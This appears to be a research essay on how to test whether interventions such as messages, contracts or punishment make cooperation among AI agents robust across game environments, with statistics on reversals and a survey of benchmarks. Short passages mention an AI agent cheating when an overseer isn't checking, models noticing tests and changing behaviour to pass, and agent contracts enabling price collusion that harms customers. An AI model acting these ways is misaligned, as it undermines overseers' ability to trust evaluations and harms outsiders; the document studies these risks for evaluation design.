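*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) combined this study with another that tested five hypotheses twice, using 12 or 13 designs for each hypothesis each time. Across the 11 estimates, τ ranged from 0.14 to 0.78 standard deviations, with a median of 0.23. When researchers repeated the same design with different groups of people, the median τ was 0.06.

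The second figure probably understates how much people differ. Holzmeister and colleagues note that most of their samples were students in Western countries. Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua object that any such estimate depends on which populations researchers sample (*Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*). For example, punishment affected contributions very differently in Boston and Athens.

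With a spread of 0.23, an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations would reverse in about 19% of environments under the normal model. To keep reversals below 5%, the average effect would have to be at least 0.38 (1.64 × 0.23). Balliet and Van Lange estimate punishment's average effect on contributions at 0.77, well above this threshold. If its spread is typical, reversals should be extremely rare, which fits how seldom punishment clearly lowers contributions. These benchmarks are rough because the estimates for designs come from only two papers, neither of which studied social dilemmas as such. The estimates also may not carry over to AI agents.

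### What a run without reversals proves

Researchers often report that an intervention helped in every environment they tried. How reassuring this is depends on the number of environments. Suppose that an intervention does harm in a share r of all environments. The chance that n random draws include no harmful one is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives an upper bound:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

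If the true share were higher than this, a run without reversals would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Environments tested, no reversals | 95% upper bound on the share of reversals |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 20 environments, the bound is close to 3/n. The experiment in which cheap talk raised language models' payoffs in all four games is compatible with harm in half of all games, even if the four had been chosen at random. A single reversal in 20 environments raises the upper bound from 14% to 22%.

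Unlike the normal model, this bound needs no assumption about how the effects are distributed, but it assumes that the researchers drew the environments at random from the population they want to describe. Four textbook games are not a random sample, and the bound doesn't apply if a team chose games in which it expected success.

The bound also assumes that the researchers know the sign of every effect. Suppose they count a reversal only if it is statistically significant, and their experiment has a 50% chance of detecting a real one. The bound then doubles, from 14% to 28% for 20 environments. If they instead count every negative estimate as a reversal, they risk false alarms.

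Finally, the environments must be independent. Twenty versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with different stories and slightly different payoffs may well all give the same sign, and would then amount to little more than one test. To see how much similarity matters, suppose 20 games belong to four families of five. With some probability, all five games in a family have the same sign, and otherwise each game's sign is independent.

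| Probability that a family shares one sign | Upper bound after 20 games without a reversal | Equivalent number of independent games |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 20 |
| 50% | 27% | about 10 |
| 80% | 42% | about 5 |
| 100% | 53% | 4 |

Adding a fifth family would therefore improve the estimate more than adding a sixth game to each of the four existing families, unless games within a family behave almost independently.

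### More environments or more repeats

A team with a fixed budget can test many environments a few times each or a few environments many times. Let s be the standard deviation of the effect measured in a single repeat, meaning one game with the intervention and one without. With n environments and m repeats in each, the squared standard error of the estimated average effect is

τ²/n + s²/(n × m).

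The second term depends only on the total number of repeats, n × m, which the budget fixes. The first term shrinks only when n grows, so extra environments always improve the estimate of μ. The table assumes 200 repeats in total, τ = 0.10 and s = 0.30.

| Environments × repeats | Standard error of the average effect | Chance of getting the sign right where the true effect is 0.10 | Upper bound if there are no reversals and every sign is right |
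|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 40 | 0.049 | 98% | 45% |
| 20 × 10 | 0.031 | 85% | 14% |
| 50 × 4 | 0.025 | 75% | 6% |
| 200 × 1 | 0.022 | 63% | 1.5% |

Running many environments with few repeats each gives the best estimate of the average effect, but it leaves the sign in any single environment highly uncertain. The very low bound in the last row therefore can't be reached in practice. With only one repeat per environment, τ is also hard to separate from noise.

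The best way to estimate τ lies in between. The variance of the estimate is roughly proportional to (τ² + s²/m)²/n. For a fixed budget, this is smallest when m = s²/τ², which makes the standard error in each environment equal to τ. With these numbers, that means nine repeats in each of about 22 environments.

Alsobay and colleagues used both approaches. Their broad first wave was the most efficient way to train a model that predicts how features interact, but it gave no standard error for any single setting. They planned 12 repeats per setting for the second wave, close to the number the formula gives for measuring spread.

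If setting up a new environment takes as much of the budget as c repeats, the best number of repeats per environment for estimating the average effect is (s/τ) × √c. Repeats with language models often use little of the budget, but somebody has to write and check each new game. If that takes as much of the budget as 25 repeats, the formula gives 15 repeats per game. A team that instead runs four familiar games 1,000 times each gets a standard error of about 0.01 in every game, but its estimate of the average effect still has a standard error of 0.05.

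## Which environments a claim of robust cooperation should cover

An upper limit on reversals applies only to the kind of environments the researchers sampled. A claim that an intervention makes cooperation robust therefore means little unless it describes those environments. Known reversals suggest which features of the environments need to vary.

### Features that can change the sign

For each feature, the table gives a reversal that researchers would miss if they kept it fixed.

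| Feature | Intervention | Where it helps | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff order | A promise to cooperate | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
| Symmetry | One player simulates the other | Stag Hunt, Chicken | Joint Project, where the players have different roles |
| Group size | Five coins spent on punishment | Ten players | Four players |
| Length | An altruist replaces a selfish player | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
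| Visibility of actions | An option to punish | Players see contributions accurately | Players see them with errors |
| Available tools | Messages between language models | Stag Hunt without punishment | Public goods game with punishment |
| Mix of co-players | Altruistic self-driving cars | All cars are altruistic | Half of them are |
| Wording | Claude 4.5 Opus replaces GPT-4o | Prisoner's Dilemma told as a story | The same game shown as bare payoffs |
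| Affected outsiders | Sellers cooperate on prices | Only the sellers count | Buyers count too |

The rows on payoff order, visibility, tools and wording are based on experiments, and the others on theory or worked examples. Of the experimental rows, the one on tools has the weakest evidence, because the two games also had different payoffs. A better test would run one public goods game with and without messages, and with and without punishment.

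The row on group size uses the earlier accounting example, in which a group of four breaks even if it spends 3 coins on punishment and a group of ten breaks even at 15. The individual return is the multiplier divided by the number of players, so researchers who change group size must also change the multiplier or the return. They have to state which one they hold fixed.

In the 490 Prisoner's Dilemma stories that Cobben and colleagues tested, two copies of GPT-4o both cooperated 79% of the time, and two copies of Claude 4.5 Opus did so 98% of the time. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the rates fell to 29% for GPT-4o and zero for Claude. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude therefore raises mutual cooperation by 19 percentage points with the stories and lowers it by 29 points without them, although the game is the same.

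The environments need to differ in several features at once. With nine features and two versions of each, there are 512 possible environments. A researcher who starts from a standard game and changes one feature at a time tests only ten of them, and never tests two changes together. In the punishment experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, one result depended on both where the coins started and whether players could contribute part of them. Changing one feature at a time could not have revealed it. If the researcher instead draws 20 of the 512 environments at random, each pair of features appears in each of its four combinations about five times. Instead of sampling at random, Alsobay and colleagues used a *Sobol sequence*, which spreads the sampled points evenly so that they don't cluster by chance.

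### The 144 two-player games

Games with two players and two actions each are one part of this range that researchers can list completely. Suppose each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, without ties. Each player has 24 possible rankings, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 games. But swapping the order in which the matrix lists a player's two actions doesn't change the game, so every game appears four times. That leaves 144 different *strict ordinal games*. If it also doesn't matter which player is A and which is B, 78 remain, which is the number that Anatol Rapoport and Melvyn Guyer found in 1966. (Cobben and colleagues credit them with the 144.)

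Twelve of the 144 are symmetric, meaning that the two players are in the same position. Let "cooperate" stand for whichever action is better for both players if both choose it. The twelve then fall into four groups:

| What is best for a player | Number of games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Do the same as the other player | 3 | Stag Hunt |
| Do the opposite of the other player | 3 | Chicken, Battle of the Sexes |
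| Always cooperate | 5 | Harmony, Deadlock |

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the only game in its group, so researchers who test an intervention only on that game cover one of the twelve symmetric games and no asymmetric ones.

Deadlock is useful for detecting agents that cooperate out of habit. Its actions are usually labelled the opposite way from those in the table, with payoffs in the order T > P > R > S, for example 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both players get 3 if they "defect" and 1 if they "cooperate", so an intervention that gets agents to choose whatever the instructions call cooperation would cut their total payoff from 6 to 2.

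Most of the 144 games are asymmetric. *TMGBench* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on all of them, counts 108 games with one equilibrium, 18 with two and 18 with none, if players do not randomise. The 18 games with none are all asymmetric, because every game in the four symmetric groups has an equilibrium. An overseer who checks an AI agent's work could be in such a game. The overseer wants to check only if the agent is cheating, and the agent wants to cheat only if the overseer isn't checking. If both randomise, a heavier fine for cheating makes the overseer check less often and leaves the rate of cheating unchanged, an effect that a test using only symmetric games would miss.

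Grouping the games further and testing one from each group can miss the difference that matters most for welfare, which is whether an equilibrium is good or bad for both players. *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) describes a scheme with just 15 classes, based on equilibria and on how each player responds to the other. It puts the Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony in the same class because in both games each player has one action that is always best, even though the resulting equilibrium is good for both players only in Harmony.

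The list of 144 games also leaves out the size of the payoffs. Raising T from 3 to 4 in the Stag Hunt matrix used earlier keeps the payoffs in the same order, but it raises the threshold for cooperating from one third to one half. A message that raises a player's confidence in the other's cooperation from 40% to 60% then changes the player's choice, whereas at the lower threshold the player would have cooperated either way.

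Changing the sizes of the payoffs can change which outcome has the highest total, even when their order stays the same. Cobben and colleagues replaced the payoffs in each scenario with 1,000 random sets ranked in the same order. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, they kept only sets in which mutual cooperation gives a higher total than one-sided defection. The outcome with the highest total changed in 67% of the sets for Chicken, mostly because the original payoffs were tied, and in none of the sets for the other games. Researchers who use Chicken should therefore vary the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

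Allowing ties increases the number of games from 78 to 726. Giving each player a third action increases it to nearly two billion, even without ties, according to Williams. The list also omits third players, repetition, hidden information, messages and people outside the game. It is a good source of payoff structures, but it covers only the first two rows of the table of features, and only in their simplest form.

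### What existing tests cover

Four large tests cover different parts of the range of environments. CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, compares cooperation mechanisms among language models. GT-HarmBench, by Cobben and colleagues, adds short passages to high-stakes stories. *Melting Pot 2.0*, by Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), expanded the Melting Pot tests for trained agents to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. The fourth test is the punishment experiment with people.

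| | CoopEval | GT-HarmBench | Melting Pot 2.0 | Punishment experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff order | Four dilemmas, with the Stag Hunt as a check | Six types, including Chicken | Shared, opposed and mixed interests | Public goods games only |
| Symmetry | One asymmetric game | Symmetric only | Both | Symmetric only |
| Players | 2 or 3 | 2 | 2 or more | 2 to 20 |
| Length | One-shot or repeated | One-shot | Many steps | 1 to 30 rounds |
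| Visibility of actions | Varied records of past play | No past play | Partial view of the map | Contributions always visible, earnings sometimes |
| Available tools | Contracts, mediators | Scripted promises, penalties, payments | Depends on the game | Chat, punishment, rewards |
| Co-players | All mixtures of six models | Mostly copies of one model | Unfamiliar agents | People from two online platforms |
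| Wording | One standard format | Stories, numbers, bare payoffs | No text | Coins start in two different places |
| Outsiders | Not counted | In the stories but not the scores | Not applicable in most games | None |
| Held back for testing | Nothing | Nothing | Co-players | 20 settings |

CoopEval's four main dilemmas have different stories and numbers of players, but simple reasoning leads to defection in all of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, defecting is better whatever the others do. In the trust game, the second player always does better by keeping the money, and a first player who realises this won't invest. In the Traveler's Dilemma, naming a price of 5 is never better than naming 4 and sometimes worse. Once both players have ruled out 5, they can rule out 4 and then 3 in the same way. None of the four resembles Chicken, so CoopEval cannot show whether a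 mechanism that builds confidence would cause crashes.

GT-HarmBench includes Chicken but leaves out Deadlock and every asymmetric game. Cobben and colleagues argue that symmetric games separate the strategic problem from differences in power, and they expect their findings to transfer to asymmetric versions. The results for simulation give some reason to doubt this. The benchmark's scores also count only the two decision-makers. In one story, two psychiatrists decide whether to rush patients through consent for a drug trial. The patients have the most to lose but have no payoffs in the matrix.

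Agapiou and colleagues suggest measuring harm to others by checking whether the other agents earn less when the tested agents arrive, and whether any loss falls on only a few of them. This covers only players in the game, so measuring harm to outsiders such as buyers or patients would require giving them payoffs too. Melting Pot also tests agents only in familiar games, so a good score is weak evidence of how they would handle a new one.

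The punishment experiment is the only one of the four that held back whole settings and predicted their results, but it covers the narrowest range of payoff orders. A combined test could apply its sampling method to the games in the other three. *TMGBench* would be an easy place to start. It does not test any mechanism, according to Cobben and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, so researchers could add one message to all 144 games and see where the message does harm.

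### A procedure for testing and reporting

Researchers should first specify the environments their claim covers. They should give a range for each feature, say whose payoffs count, and choose one outcome to measure in all of them. For example, a company might choose one-shot negotiations between two purchasing agents, with or without messages, and count the payoffs of both firms and their customers. A narrow set of environments is fine if the claim is equally narrow.

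Researchers should then draw environments from this set by a rule that others could repeat. GT-HarmBench comes fairly close. Cobben and colleagues started with 1,612 entries in a repository of AI risks, and GPT-5.1 classified 604 of them as involving strategic interaction. The model matched each of these to about three games on average and wrote a story for each match. But it kept 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories and only 65% of the Stag Hunt ones, so the final mix depends partly on how easily a language model can write a convincing Stag Hunt story.

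The mix of games can determine whether the average effect is positive or negative. By the earlier estimate, the small average gain from contracts in GT-HarmBench combines a large loss in Chicken with a moderate gain elsewhere, and the average gain would disappear if Chicken made up about 30% of the scenarios instead of 25%. Nobody knows how common situations like Chicken are in practice, so researchers should publish the effect for each type of game and let readers apply their own weights.

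Some of the environments should be held out from the design and tuning of the intervention. Holding out whole families of games is better than holding out a few variants of each, because an intervention tuned on 50 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma will probably work on a 51st. For language models, some of the wordings used to describe the games should also be new.

Before running the held-out environments, researchers should predict whether the intervention will help or do harm in each. They should compare their accuracy with that of always predicting help. If the intervention helps in 16 of 20 environments, always predicting help is right 80% of the time, so a useful theory has to identify at least some of the four failures without many false alarms. Researchers can reasonably base their predictions partly on results without the intervention, as Alsobay and colleagues did, because someone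 deciding whether to introduce it can usually observe how the group is already doing.

The final report should give the average effect, the number of environments where welfare fell, and the size of the largest fall, with a description of the environment where it happened. The worst of many noisy results usually looks worse than it is, so researchers should run that environment again and report the new estimate beside the old one. They should also report which players lost, because total welfare can rise while one player ends up much poorer, as sometimes happened to Claude under contracts.

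### Rewriting a claim about contracts

The abstract of *CoopEval* says that contracts and mediation are "most effective in achieving cooperative outcomes between capable LLM models". The data support a more limited version:

Six language models told to maximise their own points played four dilemmas with two or three players, in which simple reasoning leads to defection. When the models could write and sign contracts enforced at no cost, they achieved on average 80% of the possible gain from cooperation. They achieved 70% with mediators, 59% with repetition and at most 32% with reputation. In the Stag Hunt, contracts raised payoffs less than the other mechanisms did. The experiment did not include a game like Chicken or count effects on outsiders.

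Even this version may overstate how certain the ranking is. The reported margins for contracts (4 points) and mediators (8 points) overlap, and contracts came third in the trust game. The differences also almost vanished in a simulation where users switched to the models that earned most.

Game theory gives predictions for three environments that Tewolde and colleagues did not test. In Chicken, with the matrix used earlier, suppose both drivers sign a contract under which a driver who goes straight pays 3 to one who swerves. If the other driver swerves, going straight now gives 5 − 3 = 2, while swerving gives 3. If the other driver goes straight, swerving gives 1 + 3 = 4, while going straight causes a crash and gives 0. Swerving is better in both cases, so the contract should prevent crashes. The contracts in GT-HarmBench increased crashes because they bound only the other driver. Researchers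 who make a claim about contracts therefore have to state who signs them.

In Deadlock, selfish players already reach the best total without a contract, so a contract could only do harm. That might happen if the models signed one because it promised "cooperation". In the market with two sellers and six buyers, a contract that kept prices high would raise the sellers' combined profit by 4 coins and lower total welfare by 6. Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion, and their Traveler's Dilemma may already be an example. Its two players are sellers who do better by keeping prices high, and the scores leave out their customers.

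Running these three games with the same six models would test the predictions that contracts help in one game, bring no benefit in another and do harm in the third. If all three predictions held, the results would be better evidence of where contracts work than results from three more dilemmas in which everyone expects contracts to help.

### Objections

Some researchers think that more simulated dilemmas are the wrong way to study cooperation between AI agents. In a 2025 proposal, they argue that simple games are too unlike real situations, while complex ones make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. They add that language models are sensitive to irrelevant details, and that an agent may cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its goals. They propose instead to break cooperative behaviour into *capabilities* (what an agent can do) and *propensities* (what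 it tends to do), and test these separately. These include altruism, the ability to predict others, keeping commitments, following norms and resisting exploitation.

Llama 3.2 3B cooperated often but could seldom identify the game it was playing, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do. Testing one property at a time lets researchers use many small tasks, so the results depend less on any single story.

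Researchers can't predict outcomes from a list of an agent's properties unless they also know what each property does in each environment. Altruism raises the total payoff in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and can lower it in a repeated one. Trying to influence how another agent learns leads to cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and losses in the Tandem game. Supporters of testing agents for properties accept that whether a property is desirable depends on the context, and they would keep simulations for testing predictions. Property tests can therefore be combined with analysis of the environment. For example, researchers could test how confident an agent is that others will cooperate, then use the theory of the game to predict whether a reassuring message will help.

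Calling an intervention "robust" is useful only in relation to a stated set of environments. Testing a finite number of environments cannot prove that an intervention never does harm anywhere. No intervention that changes what someone does could meet that standard, because one can always imagine an outsider who loses a great deal from the change. Within a stated set, even an infinite one, researchers can test a random sample of environments to estimate an upper limit on how common reversals are.

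The objection is stronger when a rare reversal would be a disaster. A sample of 59 environments without a reversal is still consistent with harm in up to 5% of cases, and one of those could be a war. In addition to random sampling, a separate team should then try to build the most harmful environment it can within the stated limits. The cases it finds belong in the list of worst results but not in the average, because they were not chosen at random.

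Language models may recognise textbook games or realise that they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another model read 2,666 samples of reasoning from ten models and look for signs that a model had noticed the test and changed its behaviour to pass. It found such signs in 9 samples (0.34%). This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can notice a test without writing it down, and only summaries of the reasoning were available for five of the ten models.

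Recognising the game is much more common than this, since the best models could name the type of game from the story more than 95% of the time. This is no problem if the model then works out what the game's payoffs imply, but it could instead repeat a textbook answer from its training data. Researchers can distinguish the two by writing a story that sounds like a Prisoner's Dilemma but has the payoffs of Deadlock or Chicken. A model that relies on the familiar story will choose as if the payoffs were those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

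Test recognition can also distort the measured effect of an intervention, even when the control group sees the same game. If a model already behaves well because it recognizes a possible test, adding a message or a contract can improve its behavior only slightly, so the intervention will look less useful than it is. Hiding the test in ordinary work, as in the information-sharing tasks that Yadav and colleagues used, should reduce this distortion.
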